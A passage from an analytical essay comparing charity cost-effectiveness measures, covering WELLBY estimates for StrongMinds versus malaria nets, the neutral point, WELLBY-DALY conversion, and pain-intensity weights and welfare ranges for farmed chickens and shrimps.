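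GiveWell also took off 20% because clients may tell interviewers what they think the interviewers want to hear, 15% because journals tend to publish the more impressive trials, and 25% because programmes often get worse as they grow. It doubted that six weeks of group therapy would help for as long as the institute assumed. Finally, it counted a standard deviation as only 1.56 points of life satisfaction, because most of the trials had measured depression, and someone who is no longer depressed isn't necessarily very satisfied with life. GiveWell called these adjustments subjective and thought that anything from 3 to 57 WELLBYs per $1,000 was possible.

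The Happier Lives Institute's *Response to GiveWell's assessment of StrongMinds* (2023) pointed out that the cut from 10.5 to 1.8 came from seven judgement calls, not new evidence. The institute found about half of the cut plausible or better, though it was unsure how large most of those reductions should be. It rejected the other half, which came from the figures for households and for how long the benefit lasts.

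The institute's estimate has since fallen to match GiveWell's. By late 2023 it had lowered the household share to 16% and taken off 36% for publication bias. *The wellbeing cost-effectiveness of StrongMinds and Friendship Bench* (McGuire, Dupret and colleagues, 2024) combined 84 randomised trials of therapy in poorer countries with data more directly relevant to the charity, and estimated 1.80 WELLBYs per client. The gap between 17 and 40 WELLBYs per $1,000 is now entirely due to cost, and GiveWell's 1.8 would also come to 40 at the new price. GiveWell might not accept that, since a cheaper course could also be less effective.

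One trial involved StrongMinds itself and found very little effect. On that evidence alone, therapy would produce 6.95 WELLBYs per $1,000, slightly less than the institute's estimate of 7.55 for giving cash to poor households. McGuire and colleagues give the trial a weight of only 20%. It tested a 2019 pilot for adolescents, which a partner organisation ran with inexperienced young leaders, and 44% of the participants never came to a session. These are fair reasons to discount the trial, but doing so means that the estimate for the present programme is based mostly on trials of programmes run by others.

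The Happier Lives Institute's *Against Malaria Foundation comprehensive summary* puts the value of each life saved by nets at 20 to 267 WELLBYs, depending on one's philosophical view. At $2,941 per life saved, that is 7 to about 90 WELLBYs per $1,000. GiveWell used 70 per $1,000, and so concluded that StrongMinds was about a quarter as cost-effective as nets. The institute complained that GiveWell had adopted the assumptions most favourable to saving lives without mentioning that other reasonable ones reverse the ranking.

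GiveWell also made an argument that didn't depend on any of the inputs. On the institute's 2022 figures, offering therapy to 19 people did as much good as preventing the death of a young child. GiveWell found this hard to believe, and its own best guess implied that it would take 137 people. It admitted that intuitions like this are weak evidence. Using them is also somewhat circular, since a measure of wellbeing is supposed to help where intuition can't be trusted. But a funder can hardly ignore them if it has no other way to check a long series of multiplications.

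All these figures depend on the assumption that a point of life satisfaction is the same amount of welfare wherever it falls on the scale and whoever reports it. Calculating the figure for nets also requires a neutral point.

### Equal steps

In 2019 Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang argued that surveys of this kind can't even show which of two groups is happier on average unless researchers make strong assumptions about what the answers mean. Bond and Lang treated the answers as ordinal, meaning that they have an order but no set distance between steps. They could then reverse virtually any finding in the field by stretching some steps and shrinking others, without changing the order of the answers.

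Whether a particular finding can be reversed depends on where on the scale people move. If a programme changes people's answers, the average changes by

g₀s₀ + g₁s₁ + … + g₉s₉,

where gₖ is the size of the step from k to k + 1, and sₖ is the change in the share of people who answer above k. If no share falls and at least one rises, the sum is positive whatever the sizes of the steps. The sign can flip only if the programme moves people up in one part of the scale and down in another.

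The size of the effect, however, depends on how large each step on the scale is. Suppose therapy lifts 100 people from 3 to 4 for a year, and a housing programme lifts 80 people from 7 to 8 for the same period. Both do good on any scale that keeps the answers in order. If the steps are equal, therapy does more good, by 100 to 80. If the step from 7 to 8 is 1.5 times as large as the step from 3 to 4, housing does more, by 120 to 100. An economist asking whether unemployment makes people less satisfied only needs the sign of the effect, but a metric is meant to help with choices like a donor's, which depend on which programme does more good per dollar.

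Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, tested how far both kinds of result depend on equal steps. (Kaiser also chairs the board of the Happier Lives Institute.) They first asked about 1,100 people in Britain and the United States a life satisfaction question. The participants then dragged markers for the answers 1 to 9 along a line, with 0 and 10 fixed at its ends, to show how far apart the answers had seemed. Each person got a score for unevenness, from 0 if all the steps were equal to 1 if a single step took up the whole line. Among those who passed checks on attention and understanding, the average was 0.17. More than a third said they had meant the steps to be equal, and very few scored above 0.5. Other methods, such as comparing people's ratings of their own height with their height in centimetres, mostly gave similar or lower averages.

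Kaiser and Lepinteur then reproduced 73 wellbeing papers from leading economics journals, with about 28,000 coefficients estimating how various factors relate to wellbeing. About 60% of the coefficients changed sign on some scale that kept the answers in order. Bond and Lang's worry is real, but many of those scales are very strange. With unevenness of 0.15 to 0.20, close to what people had reported, the share fell to about 25%. Even this overstates the problem, because four fifths of the coefficients were for background variables and did not appear in the papers. Plausible scales almost never reversed the sign of statistically significant main findings.

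Estimates of the relative sizes of effects were much less reliable. Economists often express the harm of unemployment as the rise in income that would make up for it, which they calculate by dividing the unemployment coefficient by the income coefficient. In the papers that reported both, the average ratio could range from 2 to 5 under plausible scale use, and from 1 to 10 if any order-preserving scale was allowed. In a separate sample of 1.2 million Americans, someone on the median income would need another $226,000 a year to make up for being unemployed if the steps on the scale were equal, and between $186,000 and $312,000 if they were plausibly uneven.

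If comparisons between charities are about as sensitive as this, therapy, which leads cash by more than five to one, would stay ahead. The comparison between therapy and nets is much closer, and uneven steps on the scale could affect it more because the two figures use different parts of the scale. A saved life counts for the whole distance from the neutral point up to the level at which the person will live, whereas therapy moves a client a short way from wherever depression had left her. These ranges may be somewhat too wide, since the steps seem to be uneven in different places for different people, and those differences could partly cancel out in a large sample.

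Miles Kimball, an economist who works on these surveys, thinks the question is as much ethical as technical. Someone who cares about inequality may want a step from 3 to 4 to count for more than a step from 7 to 8, even if the two feel equally large. Even perfect evidence about how people space their answers would then only partly determine how much a point at each level should count.

### Whether people use the scale alike

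If one person answers 6 and another 8, the second may be more satisfied, or may just tend to choose higher numbers. Harsanyi's sum requires units that are comparable between people, and the WELLBY relies on the assumption that everyone's points are comparable.

Daniel Benjamin, Kimball and three other economists tried to check this with "calibration questions". Benjamin presented the results in March 2026 at a workshop run by The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research. The Unjournal's *Workshop Summary* (2026) covers them. About 10,000 Americans rated their own satisfaction over the past year from 0 to 100. They also read short descriptions of a bad, a middling and a good life, and rated how satisfied they would have been with each. In three other questions, they saw a circle and said how dark it was.

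Everyone rates the same described lives and the same circles, so differences in these ratings should mostly reflect how people use numbers. If Carla rates every described life 15 points higher than Dan does, and also rates her own life 15 points higher than he rates his, they are most likely equally satisfied. Some people also spread their answers more widely than others, so Benjamin and colleagues estimated both a shift and a stretch for each person, then converted all the answers to a common scale.

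People who gave the described lives higher ratings did tend to rate their own lives higher too (the correlation was 0.39). The correction changed the sizes of the main results but not their signs. The coefficient for income rose from 3.65 to 5.93, which suggests that richer people are stricter raters. The coefficient for unemployment went from −5.83 to −7.21, so its size relative to the income coefficient fell from 1.6 to 1.2. Kimball and a co-author, Ori Heffetz, told the workshop that the correction could change the price put on unemployment by a factor of five, but these coefficients imply a far smaller change.

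Some evidence suggests that the correction works. After it, people's ratings of their height and weight matched their reported measurements better, and for weight the correlation rose from 0.23 to 0.51. Kaiser, who had reviewed the paper, called this strong evidence of an improvement but saw a dilemma in choosing the questions. Everybody sees the same circle, but people may use numbers differently for circles than for their lives. The described lives are closer to the real question, but readers fill in the missing details differently, and a poor reader may imagine a poorer person than a rich reader does. Benjamin replied that these differences do little harm unless people ignore the description altogether.

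In a trial of therapy, random assignment puts strict and generous raters into both groups in roughly equal numbers, so stable differences between people matter less than any change the treatment makes to how they answer. A woman who has spent six weeks learning to see her troubles differently might call the same life a 5 instead of a 4. A survey would record that as a gain, and on some theories of welfare it would be one. Kaiser told the workshop that nobody yet knows whether cash, therapy or nets have this effect. Researchers could start to find out by adding two described lives to the survey in each trial. The Unjournal's reviewers thought that differences in scale use might be less serious than some had feared, but wanted to see whether the method works in poor countries.

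Such questions wouldn't necessarily catch someone who gives a high score to please the interviewer. At the workshop, Peter Hickman of Coefficient Giving, a large funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, named this as a main reason for his caution about self-reported wellbeing, as GiveWell had three years earlier. The Happier Lives Institute had replied to GiveWell that, in studies, telling participants what result the researchers expect has only a small effect on their answers. GiveWell doubted that a sentence from an interviewer could undo the expectations people had formed over weeks of therapy, and that doubt seems reasonable. Kimball suggested asking people in trials for both a rating and a measurement of something like their weight, so that researchers could tell an answer meant to please from a real change.

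### The neutral point

The estimate for therapy doesn't need a neutral point, because the client is alive with or without therapy and only the difference in her score counts. Valuing a saved life requires comparing years of living with no years at all. The usual method subtracts the neutral point from the person's expected satisfaction and multiplies the result by the years gained.

*Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes* (Dupret and Plant, 2026) gives the example of someone who would live another thirty years at 7 out of 10. If the neutral point is 5, saving that life is worth (7 − 5) × 30 = 60 WELLBYs. If it is 2, saving the same life is worth (7 − 2) × 30 = 150.

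They also collected eight survey estimates, which range from 0.56 to 6.05 and average 2.82. Six of them show how much the estimate depends on the question asked.

| What the survey asked | Who answered | Neutral point |
|---|---|---|
| When is life worse than dying? | 70 people in Ghana and Kenya | 0.56 |
| When is life no longer worth living? | 79 people in the UK | 1.26 |
| How much time would you trade for a better life? | 75 people in the UK | 2.00 |
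| Which of these policies that prevent deaths is better? | 1,800 people in Brazil, China and the UK | 2.39 |
| Where do satisfied and dissatisfied balance? | 128 people in the UK | 5.30 |
| What level is just acceptable for living another year? | 101 people, probably in the UK | 6.05 |

Larger samples would make each of these figures more precise but wouldn't remove the differences between them, because they come from questions about different things. There is no obvious answer in theory either. The middle of the scale seems natural, since someone who is neither satisfied nor dissatisfied presumably has a welfare of zero, but it would make saving the lives of the many people who report less than 5 count as a harm. A neutral point of 0 avoids this but implies that no life can be bad, however much agony it contains. Dupret and Plant consider the numbers in between somewhat arbitrary. They suggest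 that the answer depends on what welfare is. A hedonist could put the neutral point of a happiness scale at 5, where people are neither happy nor unhappy. Someone who thinks welfare is satisfaction with life might let each person decide their own neutral point.

For nets, the institute assumes that a person saved from malaria lives another 50 years at 4.95 out of 10. It adds about 20 WELLBYs per life saved for the grief that families are spared and the higher incomes of people whom nets protect. The last two columns below apply these assumptions to two costs per life saved, the institute's $2,941 and the $5,500 that GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* gives as the average for the foundation's nets in 2022–2024.

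| Neutral point | WELLBYs per life saved | Per $1,000, at $2,941 a life | Per $1,000, at $5,500 a life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 267 | 91 | 49 |
| 0.5 (GiveWell's choice) | 242 | 82 | 44 |
| 2 | 167 | 57 | 30 |
| 2.82 (average of the surveys) | 126 | 43 | 23 |
| 5 | 17 | 6 | 3 |

If therapy produces 40 WELLBYs per $1,000, nets produce more at the lower cost if the neutral point is below about 3.0, but at the higher cost only if it is below about 0.9. If therapy produces 17, as GiveWell estimated, nets produce more even at the higher cost if the neutral point is below about 3.5. Most of the survey estimates of the neutral point lie between 0.9 and 3.5, so a donor who accepts every other number here could still rank either charity first.

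The only estimate from African respondents is the lowest, and it favours nets. It seems right to give some weight to the views of people in the countries where these charities work, but 70 people's answers to one difficult question are very weak evidence.

The second philosophical choice is how bad death is for people of different ages. The calculation so far assumes that death is bad because it deprives someone of all the good years ahead, a view philosophers call deprivationism. Others hold that a baby has a weaker interest in its own future than an adult has, because the baby has so little psychological connection to the person it would become. *Using Subjective Well-Being to Estimate the Moral Weights of Averting Deaths* estimates that preventing the death of a child under five is worth as much as doubling 154 people's consumption for a year on the first view, and 33 people's on the second.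 Someone who agrees with Epicurus that death isn't bad for the one who dies would count only the 20 or so WELLBYs from grief and income.

The Happier Lives Institute takes no position on any of this. In 2023 it added the Against Malaria Foundation to its top charities, after its estimate for therapy fell. The institute's *Charities we don't currently recommend* now lists the foundation, on the grounds that its value depends too heavily on philosophical views about saving lives. That is candid, but declining to recommend nets because the comparison is unresolved affects donors much as deciding that therapy is better would. The institute also plans to revisit its figures for nets, and says it has no direct evidence of how malaria affects wellbeing.

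### Converting between WELLBYs and DALYs

Most trials of global health programs measure deaths and illness, and few measure life satisfaction. To compare these programs with therapy, a funder needs a rate for converting between DALYs and WELLBYs.

The simplest method uses the neutral point again. Suppose people in full health typically report 8. If being dead is equivalent to 2, a healthy year is worth 6 WELLBYs, and the 1.8 WELLBYs from a course of therapy equal 0.3 healthy years. If being dead is equivalent to 5, a healthy year is worth 3 WELLBYs, and the same therapy equals 0.6 healthy years. The Treasury's guidance similarly uses a neutral point to put a money value on the WELLBY. It cites the survey that gave 2.00 in the table, and Dupret and Plant say that survey is not available anywhere.

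Another method estimates the exchange rate from data on people who are ill. The institute compared the disability weights of 16 conditions with the life satisfaction of older Europeans who had them. The two measures disagreed about mental illness. Depression was associated with a loss of more than one point of life satisfaction, the largest of all, while physical conditions with similar weights were associated with much smaller losses. Samuel Dupret told the workshop that the public rates moderate mobility problems about as bad as moderate mental illness, but that people who live with these conditions report much larger losses from mental illness. Any single exchange rate would therefore undervalue therapy for depression, overvalue knee replacements, or both.

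Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, converts wellbeing into DALYs through income. It works out how many doublings of income a gain in wellbeing is worth, how many doublings a saved life is worth, and how many DALYs correspond to that life. The first step divides by the effect of income on life satisfaction, which Benjamin's correction raised by more than 60%. If the same correction applied in poor countries and left the effect of therapy unchanged, therapy would be worth nearly 40% less in doublings of income, and so in DALYs. The Unjournal's *Wellbeing Pivotal Questions* (2026) reports that some funders treat one standard deviation on either measure as equal to one on the other. This is convenient, but it largely assumes the relationship between the measures that a conversion is meant to establish.

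The DALY isn't entirely fixed either. Dean Jamison, who helped to create it, told the workshop that economists judging value for money usually discount future years, so that a child's death counts as about 30 DALYs, whereas the Global Burden of Disease study counts 70 or 80. A rate calculated for one version would be wrong by more than a factor of two for the other. Jamison had also found that about half of the 25 non-fatal conditions he considered most important had no readily available disability figure.

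The workshop brought together about 27 researchers and people from funding organisations, but it didn't produce a joint statement or an agreed exchange rate. Kaiser and the researchers who had developed calibration questions wanted future trials to include those questions, and nobody in the published summary argued that life satisfaction data are useless. Heffetz thought no metric was ready to be used for decisions without human judgement. He said that when health measures put mental health at the bottom and wellbeing measures put it at the top, people will have to think it through, as they always have.

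The funders drew different lessons. Matt Lerner of Founders Pledge said that its estimates and the institute's for the same programmes differ by at most a factor of two to five. He said this matters a lot when dividing a budget but is small compared with the differences across philanthropy. His team mainly wants to know whether one programme is ten or a hundred times better than another, and a rough conversion may be enough for that. Hickman said that Coefficient Giving had no standard value for a unit of wellbeing and was open to seeing this as a blind spot. He noted at the end that the group had never discussed how bad death is, which he thought was probably the main question in choosing between improving lives and saving them.

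Michael Plant, who founded the Happier Lives Institute, agreed that his approach doesn't answer that question. He compared it to a train, which is powerful but only goes where there are rails. He said it can rank programmes that improve people's lives, but he had no solution for comparing them with saving lives or helping animals.

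## Hours of pain in farmed animals

A hen can't rate her life from 0 to 10, so a donor can't use WELLBYs to choose between therapy for people and better barns for hens. The Welfare Footprint Institute, which studies farmed animals, instead estimates how long they spend in pain. It reports the time spent at each of four intensities, without combining them into one score.

The Welfare Footprint Institute's *Pain Intensity Categories* defines "pain" in this method as any bad feeling, including hunger, fear and frustration. The categories differ mainly in how much the feeling takes over the animal's attention and behaviour.

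| Category | What the animal does | What relieves the pain |
|---|---|---|
| Annoying | Behaves as usual, still plays, and ignores the pain most of the time | Drugs should make no difference |
| Hurtful | Still eats and forages, but explores and grooms less and is aware of the pain most of the time | Ordinary drugs at ordinary doses |
| Disabling | Enjoys almost nothing, often changes its activity drastically and takes little notice of its surroundings | Higher doses or stronger drugs |
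| Excruciating | Attends to nothing but the pain, and may run into danger to escape it | Perhaps only anaesthesia or unconsciousness |

Researchers can't observe an animal's pain directly, so they infer it from which activities the animal has given up, how much food or safety it will trade for relief, how far its physiology departs from normal, and how it responds to drugs. If lame birds walk normally after an ordinary dose of painkiller, their pain was probably hurtful. If only a much stronger drug helps, it was more likely disabling. A lack of cries or shaking doesn't rule out serious pain, because prey animals often hide it. The institute uses the top category cautiously, reserving it for pain that an animal would not normally tolerate for even a few seconds, such as the pain of scalding.

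The evidence often leaves a pain's category uncertain, so the method divides the hours among the categories in proportion to their probability. Suppose a broken bone hurts for ten hours, and the pain is 70% likely to be disabling and 30% likely to be hurtful. The method counts seven hours of disabling pain and three of hurtful pain. If half the birds in a flock break a bone, the average bird has 3.5 hours of disabling pain and 1.5 hours of hurtful pain.

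When three animal welfare scientists redid four of the institute's estimates for hens, the institute's figures were consistently on the cautious side. This is encouraging, but the four estimates covered only two kinds of harm, and the scientists had to work from the studies the institute had cited.

### A minute at slaughter and days of lameness

Many slaughterhouses stun chickens by passing them through electrified water. Slaughterhouses can choose electrical settings that damage the meat less, but these are also worse at making the birds unconscious. Many chickens of fast-growing breeds go lame earlier in life. The institute estimates the pain from these and other common problems in seconds per average bird, and each estimate is the midpoint of a wider range.

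| Harm | Hurtful | Disabling | Excruciating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective electrical stunning | 62 | 70 | 1 |
| Weak electrical stunning | 68 | 156 | 70 |
| Lameness in fast-growing meat chickens | 805,464 | 193,068 | 0 |
| Chronic hunger in birds kept to breed them | 15,014,160 | 7,056,000 | 0 |
| Caged hens' inability to behave naturally | 10,930,500 | 1,165,500 | 0 |
| Removal and transport of cage-free hens | 41,184 | 90,180 | 2 |
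| Broken breastbones in cage-free hens | 5,201,352 | 371,952 | 0 |

Some of these comparisons are easy. For example, chronic hunger is worse for a bird than lameness, because it causes more hours of both hurtful and disabling pain, and neither causes excruciating pain. The Welfare Footprint Institute says its method can already rank most problems and farming systems, but only 8 of the 21 pairs in this table have a clear ranking. In the other 13, one harm causes more excruciating pain and the other causes more of the milder kinds. The institute used the table to illustrate difficult trade-offs, so the share of clear rankings may well be higher elsewhere.

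Weak stunning and lameness are one of the difficult pairs. The first causes 70 seconds of excruciating pain, and the second causes 193,068 seconds (about 54 hours) of disabling pain. If one second of excruciating pain is as bad as w seconds of disabling pain, the two harms are equally bad when

70w = 193,068,

which makes w about 2,760. Weak stunning is the worse harm only if a second of excruciating pain is worse than 46 minutes of disabling pain. (The institute rounds this threshold up to 3,000, though its text sets the hours of the most severely lame birds beside it instead of the average.)

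Counting hurtful pain as well raises the threshold. If hurtful pain is a quarter as bad as disabling pain, w has to be about 5,600, and if the two are equally bad, about 14,300. The estimates also leave out other problems that lameness causes, such as infection, dehydration and poor sleep, and including them would raise the threshold further.

Averages can hide the birds that suffer most. With effective stunning, the average bird feels one second of excruciating pain. A bird that is still conscious when it reaches the scalding tank feels 116 seconds, so the average would be the same if this happened to one bird in 116 and the rest felt no excruciating pain. The difference matters to anyone who gives priority to the worst-off. The lamest birds feel about 1.6 million seconds of disabling pain, and the scalded bird's excruciating pain outweighs this if one second of it counts for more than about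 13,700 seconds of disabling pain.

The threshold of 2,760 is for deciding which harm is worse. A funder choosing between campaigns also has to consider how much of each harm a reform would remove and at what cost, which could make the threshold far lower. Replacing weak stunning with effective stunning spares each bird 69 seconds of excruciating pain. If a slower-growing breed halved the disabling pain from lameness, the threshold would fall to about 1,400. If the stunning reform also cost a tenth as much per bird as the breed change, the threshold would fall to about 140.

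### How much worse excruciating pain is

Hardly anyone has measured how people trade the intensity of pain against its duration. Brendan Carvalho and colleagues asked 37 women about such trades before and after they gave birth. The women generally preferred two hours of pain at 5 out of 10 to one hour at 10, and 18 hours at 1 to two hours at 9. The second preference implies that pain at 9 is more than nine times as bad as pain at 1. But about a third chose the shorter, more intense pain.

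In 1980 Wallenstein and colleagues studied patients who had cancer or were recovering from surgery. On the curve that best fits the surgical patients' answers, the highest of eight pain categories is about 500 times the lowest. But the lowest category seems to have meant no pain at all, and the ratio falls to about 19 if the comparison starts from "weak". Someone using this study to set a weight for animals could get either figure, depending on which word they match with "annoying". Probably few of these patients were in excruciating pain as the institute defines it, since its examples include severe burns over much of the body.

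Several groups have set weights anyway. Rethink Priorities' *Quantifying and prioritizing shrimp welfare threats* used the four categories to compare 18 problems on shrimp farms, then combined the categories to find which problem caused the most harm. In other work, Rethink Priorities converted the categories into DALYs by comparing their definitions with conditions in the Global Burden of Disease study. A year of hurtful pain was equivalent to 0.1 to 0.25 DALYs, a year of disabling pain to 2 to 10, and a year of excruciating pain to 60 to 150. The weights for disabling and excruciating pain are well above the DALY's usual maximum of 1, and they imply that excruciating pain is 6 to 75 times as bad as disabling pain.

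Ambitious Impact, which helps people to start new charities, went further and merged intensity and species into one number. Ambitious Impact's *SADs (Suffering-Adjusted Days)* (2024) defines one SAD as a day of disabling pain for one human. For other cases, the main formula is

SADs = probability of sentience × welfare range × time in pain × intensity weight.

If an animal is 80% likely to be sentient and has half the welfare range of a human, a day of disabling pain for that animal counts as 0.4 SADs. The organisation averaged this figure with a cruder one based on the assumption that animals' welfare gets worse in proportion to their death rate. It took the weights for pain intensity from academic studies, outside experts and its staff.

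Those weights have been unstable. In 2025 Ambitious Impact combined two sets of weights, one on which excruciating pain was 7 times as bad as hurtful pain and another on which it was about 63,000 times as bad, and arrived at a ratio of roughly 1,000. In June 2026, Fairless, Murar and Cox announced the current version in *Growth Research, a Methods Site, and SADs 2.0 (AIM Research Update)*. Its ratio is 48, with hurtful pain weighted at 0.244, disabling pain at 1 and excruciating pain at 11.7.

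Vasco Grilo, who has published many such estimates, objected in the comments on the announcement that this makes 16 hours of hurtful pain as bad as 20 minutes of severe burning or dismemberment. Grilo thought practically everyone would prefer the 16 hours. In other calculations, Grilo has treated excruciating pain as 10,000 times as bad as disabling pain. These sets of weights lead to very different conclusions about stunning and lameness.

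| Weights | Hurtful | Disabling | Excruciating | Badness of lameness relative to weak stunning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pain counts the same | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3,400 times |
| SADs, 2026 | 0.244 | 1 | 11.7 | 390 times |
| DALY conversions, lowest ratio | 0.025 | 1 | 6 | 370 times |
| DALY conversions, highest ratio | 0.05 | 1 | 75 | 43 times |
| Grilo | 0.1 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.4 times |

Lameness is worse than weak stunning on every set of weights except Grilo's, where weak stunning is about 2.6 times as bad. Even on Grilo's weights, chronic hunger is about 12 times as bad per bird as weak stunning, though it affects breeding birds, which are far fewer than birds raised for meat.

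Grilo's objection seems right about burning and dismemberment, but it doesn't justify a ratio as high as 10,000. The disagreement is partly about what the categories mean. To apply studies of human pain, a researcher who revised the weights for Ambitious Impact had to match hurtful pain with 4.8 on a 0-to-10 scale and excruciating pain with 10. A woman in labour may call her pain a 10 without meaning that it is as bad as severe burns. Grilo offered to bet $10,000 that more than two thirds of people would choose ten hours of hurtful pain over 12 minutes of excruciating pain. The researcher would bet only $100, and expected to win easily with one wording of the question and lose easily with another.

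People who give excruciating pain lexical priority would reject all these weights and rank weak stunning as the worse harm.

### Whether to merge the four figures

The Welfare Footprint Institute declines to choose weights because it thinks the evidence can't support any. It also points out that a merged figure obscures what the animals went through. Ten minutes of excruciating pain is easy to understand, but a total in "disabling-equivalent" hours could represent brief agony or months of discomfort. The institute suggests calculating the weight at which a decision would change, such as the 2,760 above, and then asking whether that weight is believable.

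Merging the four categories of pain into one total also makes that total depend heavily on the figures that are hardest to get right. Suppose an animal spends ten minutes in each category. The total is a little under two hours of disabling pain if excruciating pain is ten times as bad as disabling pain, and about 167 hours if it is a thousand times as bad. Excruciating pain makes up at least 90% of the total in both cases, so an error of a few minutes in its duration would matter more than almost anything else in the estimate.

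The main argument for merging is that people make these trade-offs whether or not they write them down. A charity that campaigns for more space in barns instead of better slaughter has decided that long, milder pain is the more important problem. If it publishes the weight it used, others can dispute that weight. Grilo adds that unstated trade-offs are harder to improve.

Even the Welfare Footprint Institute has to weigh the intensity of pain against its duration. According to *Monthly Spotlight Welfare Footprint Institute*, the institute looks for reforms that would prevent the longest time in pain, "particularly intense pain". It sometimes adds up the hours in different pain categories without weighting them, to give a single figure for time in pain. That total is accurate as a measure of time, but using it to measure suffering treats a second of scalding as no worse than a second of hurtful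 pain.

Governments have a more specific reason to want one number. Many of them judge regulations by adding up costs and benefits in money, as Fischer (2025) notes in *Beyond ordinal scales*. Economists could ask people how much they would pay to help animals, but the answers hardly change with the number of animals. In a well-known survey, people said they would pay about the same to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migrating birds. Economists could instead value a fixed improvement for one animal and multiply by the number of animals, which requires a cardinal scale.

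Some economists have built such scales from grades that animal scientists intended only as rankings. One gives an animal 0 to 4 points for how badly its conditions violate each of the Five Freedoms, a widely used list that includes freedom from hunger, pain and fear. Its welfare is then

1 − (total points ÷ 15).

Fischer points out that this scoring treats all five freedoms and all steps between grades as equally important. Strangely, an animal in very severe pain whose other four freedoms are intact then counts as better off (1 − 4/15, or about 0.73) than an animal with a mild problem under each of the five (1 − 5/15, or about 0.67).

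Fischer thinks that animal scientists should help to improve these scales instead of refusing to take part, because governments will go on comparing costs and benefits anyway. He compares a welfare score to the colours that hospitals use to sort emergency patients, which leave out a great deal about each patient but help staff decide whom to treat first. This is a fair defence of simplification, but a hospital can check its sorting by seeing which patients get worse. Nobody has a comparable way to check whether excruciating pain should count for 12 or 10,000 times as much as disabling pain.

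Ambitious Impact now mostly agrees with the institute. In April 2026 it decided to prioritize separate results for the four intensities and keep the merged figure only for information. Morgan Fairless, one of the three who announced the new version, doubted that anyone would ever be very confident about the weights. Fairless would rather spend research money on how much pain different farming systems cause, because the separate figures are already good enough for reasonable guesses about what helps animals.

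That seems sensible when a reform clearly reduces every kind of pain, but some prominent reforms don't. Grilo gives the example of moving hens from furnished cages, a less barren kind of cage, to cage-free barns. The institute estimates that cage-free hens spend less time in annoying and hurtful pain, but it is unclear whether they spend less time in disabling or excruciating pain. Someone who thinks intense pain is vastly worse can't tell from these figures whether the reform reduces suffering. Assigning a weight to each kind of pain would not be enough to resolve this, because the time estimates are uncertain too.

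*Animal welfare has an evidence problem* (matthes, 2026), written by a former donor to animal charities, argues that even some of the best-known reforms rest on surprisingly weak evidence. In the institute's comparison of conventional cages with cage-free barns, most of the difference comes from the frustration of hens that can't behave naturally. It isn't obvious how to score that frustration, and the comparison leaves out chronic stress from attacks by other hens, which is probably worse in barns. Better studies of hens could reduce these doubts even if people disagree about weights.

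### An hour for a chicken and an hour for a shrimp

Even if everyone agreed on the weights, an hour of disabling pain might be worse for a chicken than for a shrimp. Rethink Priorities tries to account for this by estimating each species' welfare range, the difference between the best and worst its members can feel. The estimates assume hedonism, and they assume that equal amounts of welfare count equally whoever has them.

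Nobody can measure the intensity of a feeling directly, so the researchers started with the functions that feelings might serve. Pleasure and pain may help an animal recognize what is good or bad for it, choose between options, or learn. The researchers searched the scientific literature on 11 farmed species for evidence of more than 100 traits that might be related to these functions. One trait was the ability to stop doing something that no longer earns a reward and switch to something else. When they found no evidence about a trait, they counted that against the species.

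The team used simulation to combine the results of several models. It then adjusted them for the possibility that some species experience more per second than others, and for the probability that each species is sentient. On the resulting scale, humans have a range of 1.

| Species | Middle estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.515 | 0.005 to 1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.332 | 0.002 to 0.869 |
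| Shrimps | 0.031 | 0 to 1.149 |

A figure of 0.332 means roughly that the best and worst moments of a chicken's life are a third as intense as a human's, after allowing for the chance that chickens feel nothing. It doesn't account for lifespan, and it doesn't mean that three chickens are worth one person.

To compare a reform with a health programme, Rethink Priorities converts the gain into DALYs. Suppose a cage-free barn moves a hen from half as badly off as she could be to a quarter as badly off, and her welfare range is a tenth of a human's. If both species can feel bad as intensely as they can feel good, the gain is 25% × 0.1, or 0.025 DALYs per hen per year. With the middle estimate of a chicken's welfare range, the gain is 0.083. Across the 90% range, it runs from 0.0005 to 0.217, a more than 400-fold difference. The gain also depends on the assumption of symmetry, since in the original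 example it would be 0.225 instead of 0.025 if chickens could feel nine times as bad as they could feel good and human welfare never fell below neutral.

Because the ranges are so wide, the choice between the middle estimate and the average matters. *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions* reports both for a version of the estimates that includes neuron counts. For chickens, both are about 0.33. For shrimps, the middle estimate is 0.029 but the average is 0.19, because a small chance of a very large welfare range pulls the average up. Suppose a fund can spare either one chicken or five shrimps an hour of disabling pain. Sparing the chicken does more good by the middle estimates (0.327 against 0.145), but sparing the shrimps does more good by the averages (0.95 against 0.326). Someone who wants to do the most expected good should use the averages, but these depend heavily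 on the most speculative part of the estimate.

Brobin (2026), in *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project*, thinks people trust the project's figures too much. A species may get a low score because it lacks a trait or because nobody has looked for that trait. The scoring mostly records only whether a trait is present, so shrimps and bonobos both count as social, although bonobos probably have far more complex social lives. A list of 5,000 traits might also favour cognitively sophisticated animals more than the main model's list of 48 did.

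Bob Fischer, who led the project, agreed with all these criticisms in a reply to Brobin. He called the models "toy models" that nobody should trust on their own. He added that better evidence about neglected species would raise some estimates, while grading traits by degree would lower others. To defend the figures, he relies more on a general argument that if only pleasure and pain matter, large differences between species are unlikely, and researchers shouldn't assume differences they can't justify. A later book he edited puts shrimps at 0.08, more than twice the earlier middle estimate.

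Requiring researchers to justify any difference they assume between species is reasonable, but it isn't neutral when the evidence is this thin. Assuming similarity until there is evidence against it gives little-studied animals high welfare ranges, while assuming that animals with small nervous systems feel little until there is evidence otherwise gives them very low ones.

Neuron counts are the most popular alternative. In *Quantifying Animal Well-Being and Overcoming the Challenge of Interspecies Comparisons*, Budolfson and Spears propose taking a measurable proxy such as the number of neurons, raising it to some power, and multiplying the result by how well the animal is doing and for how long. They compare this to how economists estimate people's welfare from their consumption, using a number for how quickly extra consumption loses its value. They think neuron counts might be good enough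 for a global analysis that puts animals into a few crude groups, such as mammals and insects, but would use a richer proxy for finer comparisons.

The choice of power makes an enormous difference. A shrimp has about a millionth as many neurons as a human.

| Power | A shrimp's welfare range, if a human's is 1 | Hours for a shrimp that equal one for a human |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (all species equal) | 1 | 1 |
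| 0.188 | 0.07 | 13 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| 1 (proportional to neurons) | 0.000001 | 1 million |

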